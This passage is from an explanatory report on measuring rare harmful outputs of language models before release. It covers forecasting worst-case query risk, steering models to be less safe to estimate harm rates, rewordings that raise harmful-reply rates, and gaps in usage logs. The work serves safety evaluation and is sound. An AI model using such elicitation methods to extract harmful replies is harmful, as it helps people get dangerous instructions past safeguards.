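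### Forecasting from a smaller sample

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, consider both sources of rarity. They first measure the probability that each query produces the behaviour, even when that probability is far below 1%. They then use the riskiest queries in a small sample to predict the risk of the worst query in a much larger one.

Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only 1 query in $n$ exceeds. The method assumes that $-\log(-\log Q(n))$ increases linearly with $\log n$, and it fits the line to the ten riskiest queries. Suppose $Q(100)$ is $10^{-8}$ and $Q(1{,}000)$ is $10^{-6}$. The exponent's magnitude has fallen by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and under the linear assumption it falls by another quarter with every further tenfold increase in $n$. The forecast is $10^{-4.5}$ for $Q(10{,}000)$ and about $10^{-3.4}$, or 1 in 2,400, for $Q(100{,}000)$.

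Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, the average error was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

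In most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes much less compute than sampling replies but leaves out other ways of giving the same instructions. They also assumed that the small and large samples came from the same distribution of queries. Their method extrapolates to more queries of the same kind, but they acknowledge that attackers may change their queries in response to the model.

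### Borrowing cases from a less safe model

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely rare responses to a given input are. The researchers gave five models 313 undisguised harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B's most probable reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful reply.

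To avoid so much sampling, Angell and colleagues adjust the model's internal activations to make it less safe, sample replies from the altered model, and use importance weights to estimate the original model's rate. Such weights spread out on long replies when the two models differ, so they mix the original model's token probabilities into the altered model's. They can also switch to the original model after the first few tokens, so that the later tokens cancel out of the weights. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

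The altered model must be able to produce every reply that the original can, which is another overlap condition. Mixing in the original model guarantees this. The developer also needs access to the model's weights. The tests covered only single replies from models that don't reason before answering. The lowest published estimates, one of which was 5 in a trillion, are hard to check, because even 10,000 harmless replies show only that a rate is below about 3 in 10,000.

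When a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes was reworded in 25 ordinary ways, the most dangerous wording raised the chance of a harmful reply from the model Phi-4 from about 1 in a million to 19%. An estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to how the model responds to everyone who asks a similar question. To estimate a deployment rate, a developer would need to apply the method to a representative sample of prompts, which logs can supply.

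*Logit path extrapolation*, a method published in May 2026, also starts from a less safe version of the model and concerns rare responses to a given input. It blends the two models' logits, the scores from which they calculate token probabilities. The developer gives the less safe model enough weight to make harmful replies common and measures how often the blend produces them. On a logarithmic scale, this rate falls roughly in a straight line as the original model's share increases, so the developer extends the line to estimate the rate for the original model alone.

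The test used Qwen 3 4B and harmful requests that it had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to predict which of these requests would get at least one harmful reply in 100,000 attempts. Logit path extrapolation did this as well as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer replies, and it did better than importance sampling. This shows it can rank requests by risk, which is easier than estimating each rate accurately.

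A published objection is that the two models may misbehave in different ways. Suppose the original model calls a user a "buffoon" once in 100,000 replies and a "numbskull" once in a million, while the unsafe model often says "numbskull" and almost never "buffoon". Extrapolation would mostly reflect the rate of "numbskull" and predict about one insult per million replies, when the true rate is eleven per million. Importance sampling could also miss most of the insults, because samples from the unsafe model would rarely include "buffoon".

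### High rates hidden in small groups

A precise overall rate can hide a very high rate in a small group. Suppose a grader flags 70 harmful replies among 700,000, for a rate of 10 per 100,000 and a 95% interval of 7.8 to 12.6. People taking a particular blood thinner received 140 of the replies, and 7 of those (5%) were harmful, which is 500 times the overall rate. If those 7 replies had been harmless, the overall rate would be 9 per 100,000, still well inside the interval, so a reader couldn't detect the group's high rate from the overall rate alone.

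Estimating rates separately for each group would reveal the problem if the developer could identify the group. Pinterest estimates rates by country, age of content and part of the app from one daily sample. It can do this because it records how each sampled item's views divide among these categories. Estimates for smaller groups are less precise. For the blood-thinner group, 7 harmful replies out of 140 give a 95% interval of about 2% to 10%.

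Searching many groups also produces false alarms. If a developer tests 20 groups at the 5% level and none has an unusual rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look unusual, assuming the tests are independent. When the harm is rare, these false differences can be large. Suppose the developer divides the 700,000 replies into 1,000 equal groups, all with a true rate of 10 per 100,000. About two of the groups will contain two or more harmful replies by chance, giving them an observed rate about 29 times the average or more.

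The developer could investigate only groups with three or more harmful replies, which would reduce the chance of any false alarm to about 5%. But the developer would then have a two-in-three chance of missing a group whose true rate was 29 times the average.

Williams and colleagues faced the opposite risk, missing a real problem, when they divided their 5% among ten kinds of behaviour. To extend the same guarantee to those ten behaviours in each of 100 equal groups, a developer would need about 27 expected cases per group instead of 20, which would raise the threshold within each group from 0.286% to 0.39%. This increase is small compared with the hundredfold loss of sensitivity from dividing the sample.

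A better approach is to use the first search only to find suspicious groups, then test those groups on new conversations. Suppose the developer draws 7,000 of these from each of five suspicious groups. A group with the average rate would produce 0.7 harmful replies on average, while one with 29 times that rate would produce about 20. The two would be easy to tell apart, even after correcting for five tests.

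If each group makes up 0.1% of traffic, this requires about 7 million more stored conversations. A developer with fewer could generate many replies to the messages it already has, such as 50 to each of the 140 messages about the blood thinner. That would measure rare responses to those messages well but still cover only 140 ways of asking.

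## Groups for which the logs give no estimate

For some groups, the logs contain no conversations, or only the opening of each one. A larger log from the same source would have the same gap. The developer with 140 messages about a blood thinner had a different problem, because they had too few messages but could replay each one many times.

A group can be a set of users, such as a hospital's staff. It can also be a set of contexts, such as dosage questions, or a set of histories, such as conversations in which the assistant has already recommended a dose. If a developer divides all of the new model's traffic into groups that don't overlap, the overall rate of bad outcomes is

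$$V(\text{new}) = \sum_G s_G\,h_G$$

where $s_G$ is group $G$'s share of the traffic and $h_G$ is the share of its conversations that end badly. Replay measures a different rate, $t_G$, which is the share of the group's replies that a grader would flag.

A developer may know some of these numbers but not others. For the dosage questions that the old model refused, the logs give $s_G$ as 8% and replay gives $t_G$, but $h_G$ is unknown because no user has acted on an answer. For an Enterprise customer, usage counts give $s_G$, but $t_G$ and $h_G$ are unknown. For people who will sign up only because of the new model, all three are unknown.

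Reweighting fails for every group in the table, because it can only shift weight among conversations the developer already has. Carrying over a judge's past errors fails for the same reason. The other methods work for some groups.

| Group | Replay with a judge | Worst-case bounds | Random exposure | Assumption that would fill the gap | New data that would fill it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and products outside the data | No prompts to run | Possible, since usage counts give the share | Works if the test includes them | The same task goes the same way in every product | Opt-in samples, donated histories, tests run by customers |
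| Requests the old system turned away | Gives the reply but not its effects, if the log kept the request | Possible, if the developer counted the requests | Works | Harm changes slowly across the refusal boundary | A small supervised trial |
| Users and tasks the new model attracts | No prompts to run | Share unknown | Misses people who arrive after launch | Newcomers resemble recent or infrequent users | A launch in one region or language first |
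| Histories only the new model creates | First new reply only | Possible but wide | Works if whole users stay in the test long enough | Users react to a reply in the same way whichever model wrote it | Trials lasting months |
| Events after the logging window | No prompts to run | Frequency unknown | Covers only events during the test | The coming months resemble the same season last year | Monitoring after release |

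### People and products outside the data

OpenAI's replay study covered only part of ChatGPT's traffic. Williams and colleagues could include conversations with file attachments by improving their software, but that wouldn't add Temporary Chats or conversations from people who opt out of sharing their data.

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026), OpenAI trains on individual users' ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, but trains on data from ChatGPT Enterprise and the API only if the organisation opts in. Consumers missing from the logs have therefore chosen to opt out, while most missing businesses have probably just kept the default.

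Coding agents appear only in the separate test on employees' sessions, which used a subset of traffic with the full state of the code. Neither part of the study includes ChatGPT conversations with OpenAI's non-reasoning models or outside customers' use of Codex.

OpenAI's public statistics on ChatGPT use also leave out some people and conversations. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* lists the exclusions as people who opted out, users who give their age as under 18, conversations that users deleted, and accounts that OpenAI deactivated or banned. Williams and colleagues don't mention the last three in the replay study, but a developer who used such statistics to estimate who is missing from a log would overlook teenagers and banned users.

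Suppose the missing people and products make up 30% of a deployment, and the estimated rate of bad outcomes in the rest, from replay, is 0.31%. If nothing is known about the missing part, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.22% to 30.2%. Logging ten times as many consumer chats would barely change that range.

To narrow the range without new data, a developer could assume that the model behaves the same way on a given task in every product, then reweight consumer chats to match the tasks that businesses bring. The developer can't test this assumption with the consumer logs, but Anthropic has data on both kinds of customer. Anthropic (2025) found that computer and mathematical tasks made up nearly half of API traffic, over 8 percentage points more than on Claude.ai, its consumer product. Education and library tasks made up 3.6% of API traffic and 12.3% of Claude.ai traffic. Many other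 categories had similar shares on both. Reweighting by task could correct for these differences.

It couldn't correct for differences in how people work with the model. In the same report, Anthropic classed 77% of business use through the API as automation, in which the customer hands a task over, compared with about half of use on Claude.ai. Anthropic's June report (2026) found that the median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in Claude's chat and Cowork products, but the median such session in Claude Code had a single human prompt, even though the requests were similar. Someone who reads a draft in each round has more chances to catch a false claim, so the same error rate could do more harm in Claude Code, where the user typically doesn't look until the end.

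These figures describe Claude's customers, and ChatGPT's may differ. Still, they give good reason to doubt that consumer chats can represent business use, even after adjusting for topic.

Enterprise customers could run the replay on their own prompts and report only the rates. Researchers have started to collect individual users' whole histories with their agreement. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) recruited users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through a crowdsourcing platform and paid them to export and upload their ChatGPT histories. The sample isn't representative, because it contains only crowdworkers who were willing to share, but it can include people whose chats OpenAI's own researchers couldn't use. It would probably miss Temporary Chats, which don't stay in a user's history.

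### Requests the old system turned away

Refused dosage questions are an example of *selective labels*, a problem that Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named in *The Selective Labels Problem*. It arises when an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can see. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) works through the standard example, bail. A court may want to predict which defendants would miss their trial or commit another crime if released. Its records show this only for defendants whom earlier judges released, because those in jail had no opportunity to do either.

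Medicine has an older version of this problem. Doctors send only some patients for the definitive test for a disease, so the measured accuracy of a cheaper test depends on which patients they send. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the study of this "verification bias" to 1983, and cites later work in which scoring a model only on patients with known outcomes substantially distorted its apparent performance.

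A chat model's logs have the same asymmetry as the loan records that D'Amour (2025) describes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*. D'Amour was consulting for a company that made small loans. He could check a proposed system's decisions against repayment records when it rejected applicants the loan officers had approved, but not when it approved applicants they had rejected, because those applicants had never received loans.

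D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues that puts a size on the gap. Let $s$ be the share of applicants whom the officers rejected and the new system would accept. Let $\ell$ be the cost of rejecting a good borrower, taking the cost of lending to a defaulter as 1. The difference in cost between the two systems can then lie anywhere in a range of width

$$U - L = (1+\ell)\,s$$

If all of those applicants would default, the new system's errors cost an extra $s$. If all of them would repay, the new system saves $\ell s$, because the officers were wrong to reject them.

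In the running example, $s$ is 4%, the share of conversations in which the new model answers a dosage question that the old one refused. A developer who counts only harm sets $\ell$ to zero and gets the same 4-point width as the worst-case range. A developer who considers a needless refusal half as bad as a harmful answer gets a width of 6 points. Including the benefit of answering makes the comparison more uncertain because the logs don't show which refusals were needless either.

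Differences between decision-makers can narrow the range. Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method called contraction, which starts with the cases that the most lenient decision-maker accepted. The algorithm under test then rejects the riskiest of these, and the recorded outcomes of the rest give its failure rate. This avoids guessing at unseen outcomes, but it can't evaluate an algorithm more lenient than that decision-maker.

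Ben-Michael and colleagues get tighter bounds by combining records from two live systems. With human officers, nobody can find out which applicants both would have accepted. A model developer could avoid this difficulty by running two earlier models on the same prompts. An earlier release's logs may contain useful outcomes if it answered some dosage questions that its successor refused. Neither method helps with questions that every earlier release refused.

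De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for biased samples often fail even when the data include everything that influenced the earlier decisions. These corrections give more weight to accepted cases that resemble the rejected ones, and there may be no such cases if experts always reject a certain type. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also requires strict overlap to get a single value and otherwise gives bounds.

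De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using the experts' consistency to fill in some of the missing labels. If every expert would reject a case, the analyst records it as a bad risk. A developer could do the same with requests that all its reviewers consider dangerous. But the logs can't show whether the reviewers are right. If the same people wrote the refusal policy, the estimate will mostly reproduce their opinion of it.

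How much is missing also depends on where the old system stopped or redirected the request. When the model itself refuses, the log contains the question, the refusal and whatever the user tried next, so replay can show what the new model would say. A filter that discards the request before it reaches the model may leave only a count, which is enough for worst-case bounds but not for replay. If a router sends the request to a different model, the log contains that model's reply and the user's reaction to it. A harmless outcome after a cautious specialist model's answer is weak evidence about what would follow the new model's answer.

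### Users and tasks the new model attracts

Suppose the new model is the first to write good Hausa, a language with tens of millions of speakers in West Africa. Health workers there start using it to translate instructions for medicines. The old logs contain none of their requests, and replaying a million English conversations wouldn't reveal a mistranslated dose. A new tool can also lead existing users to bring tasks that are missing from the logs because they used to do them elsewhere. Williams and colleagues warn that even oversampling risky conversations would not be enough if old prompts don't bring out the risks of a new ability.

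The people who use a chatbot can change a great deal within a few years. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers the period from the product's launch in November 2022 to July 2025. Early users were disproportionately male, but the gap narrowed dramatically, and use grew faster in lower-income countries. Logs from the first months would have been a poor sample of later users.

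Tasks can change faster. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that use of Claude.ai became more varied between November 2025 and February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were released. According to The Decoder, the ten most common tasks fell from 24% of traffic to 19%, and coding was moving to the API, so some of the change may come from existing users switching products. Comparing two dates can't separate the effect of a better model from the effects of new features, new customers or the time of year.

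Worst-case bounds depend on the newcomers' share of traffic, which nobody knows before the launch. The developer can instead calculate how large that share would have to be to change a decision. Suppose 0.31% of existing users' conversations end badly, the limit for release is 0.5%, and the worst-case rate for newcomers is 5%. The overall rate stays below the limit as long as newcomers bring less than about 4% of the traffic. A sales team can debate whether a launch in a new language would stay under that share.

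*Attention to Non-Adopters* (2025) notes that interaction logs cover only active users, and suggests giving more weight to infrequent users and working directly with people who don't yet use the technology. The weighting helps only if infrequent users resemble the people who will join. A developer can't test that from the logs, but could check how well the method would have worked for the people who joined after the previous launch.

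Asking people how they would use a new model is also unreliable, because they may not describe even their past use accurately. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) asked workers on the research platform Prolific whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study, and 11% said yes. Of 408 other workers who donated their ChatGPT histories, 68% had done so. All the donors used ChatGPT at least weekly, while about 63% of the people surveyed did. Even if every "yes" in the survey came from a weekly user, the rate among weekly users would be only 18%.

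A random test on existing traffic would miss most newcomers, because they have no reason to sign up for a model they have a 1% chance of getting. Launching in one country or language first would show who arrives. The measurement also has to last long enough. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues measured traffic from 7 to 21 days after release, which leaves out the first week's experiments and anyone who joined a month later.

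### Histories only the new model creates

No logged user received one of the new dosage answers, so the logs can support an estimate for the first turn of such a conversation but not for later turns, such as a message the next morning from a user who feels dizzy.

Many real conversations run long enough for this to matter. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected 138,000 conversations from 300 people who obtained their ChatGPT histories under European data-protection law. The average conversation had 6.0 turns and lasted 16.6 hours, because people return to old threads. Conversations in the public WildChat dataset averaged 1.7 turns and 0.2 hours. Lengths vary enormously, so a minority of very long conversations may account for much of the difference, but those are also the conversations in which a new model would most influence what comes next.

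Some histories span months. The Decoder reports Anthropic's finding that people get better results the longer they have used Claude. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among surveyed users of Character.AI, a site for talking with invented characters, those who had used chatbots for longer also used them more intensively. Neither finding proves that experience changes people, because those who get little out of a chatbot tend to stop using it. If experience does change them, a log from the old model's first month can't be used to estimate how the new model will behave in its second year.

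A developer can use old logs to partly test the assumption that users react to a reply the same way whichever model wrote it. If two earlier models gave nearly the same answer to the same kind of question, the developer can compare what users wrote next. The developer can't run this test on replies that no earlier model gave, such as the dosage answers. For those, the developer has to let some users keep the new model for as long as the habit takes to form.

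### Events after the logging window

On 14 April 2026, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions made up eight times as large a share of Claude conversations as on an average day in May. They stayed about as common on the 15th and then dropped sharply, according to Anthropic. The GPT-5.4 forecast used conversations logged before February, and OpenAI checked it against traffic from March, so even a perfect match would provide little evidence about the model's behaviour during a surge of tax questions in April.

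Recurring events are the only case in this classification where more logs of the same kind can help, provided they cover more of the calendar. Anthropic found that personal conversations rose from about 35% of chat and Cowork use on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, with more questions about medicine and requests for emotional support. A log of five weekdays would under-represent both kinds of request. A full week would correct that, and a full year would also include tax season. Once the log covers two years, the developer can also test whether last year's seasonal patterns predict this year's.

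An unprecedented event is harder to allow for. Suppose regulators withdraw a common painkiller in June because it damages the liver. People will ask about it far more often than they did in the old logs, so the mix of contexts changes. The consequences of the model's answers also change. In reply to the same question, "Take two tablets" was good advice in May but is dangerous in June. This means $\mu(x,a)$ itself has changed, so overlap wouldn't be enough even if the old logs contained the exact conversation. A judge without information about the withdrawal would also pass the answer.

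A developer can write test questions about imagined events, such as a drug withdrawal or an epidemic, to find out what the model would say. These tests estimate $t_G$ for the imagined event, but not how often such events occur or what people do with the answers. Monitoring after release can supply some of that information, but only after users have received the replies.

### Whether the missing groups carry the most risk

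Some groups are missing from the estimate because of the risk they pose. A developer that trains a model to refuse certain requests usually believes answering them is dangerous, and the accounts OpenAI has banned presumably include people who tried to misuse the product. An average over the remaining traffic could easily understate the danger.

For people who withhold their data, the direction is much less clear. There is little evidence on whether they have the most sensitive conversations, as one might expect. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users, and 894 of them (79%) are absent from the chat data. With so many people missing, even a modest difference between users who shared their chats and those who didn't could make the shared chats unrepresentative.

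Sehgal and colleagues asked 767 people who had already donated their ChatGPT histories for a second set of records, and 425 provided them. Those who declined used ChatGPT about as much each day as those who agreed. This is a weak test of whether people who share data differ from people who don't, because everyone in it had already consented once and it compared how much people used ChatGPT, not what they used it for.

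Both studies also required people to opt in to sharing data, while ChatGPT users share theirs unless they opt out. Someone who ignores every request and never opens the settings would be missing from the Character.AI chats but present in OpenAI's logs. The similarity that Sehgal and colleagues found may therefore not extend to people who opt out of a default. Neither study measured how often a model misbehaves.

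The evidence on businesses differs by type of harm. Anthropic found less personal use in Claude Code and API traffic than in chat, so unhealthy emotional reliance is probably rarer there. But mistakes in automated work may be more serious, because a company can pass one faulty answer on to thousands of customers before anyone at the company reads it.

A developer can at least calculate how much riskier the missing traffic would have to be to change the decision. If the missing traffic makes up 30% of the deployment and the harm rate for the rest is 0.31%, the overall rate exceeds 0.5% only if the missing part is more than about three times as harmful as the rest. The two studies of data sharing don't show whether people who withhold their data differ by that much from people who share it. A difference that large is plausible for requests that the old system refused on safety grounds. In the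 running example, the new model's dosage answers end badly 2% of the time, eight times the rate for general questions.
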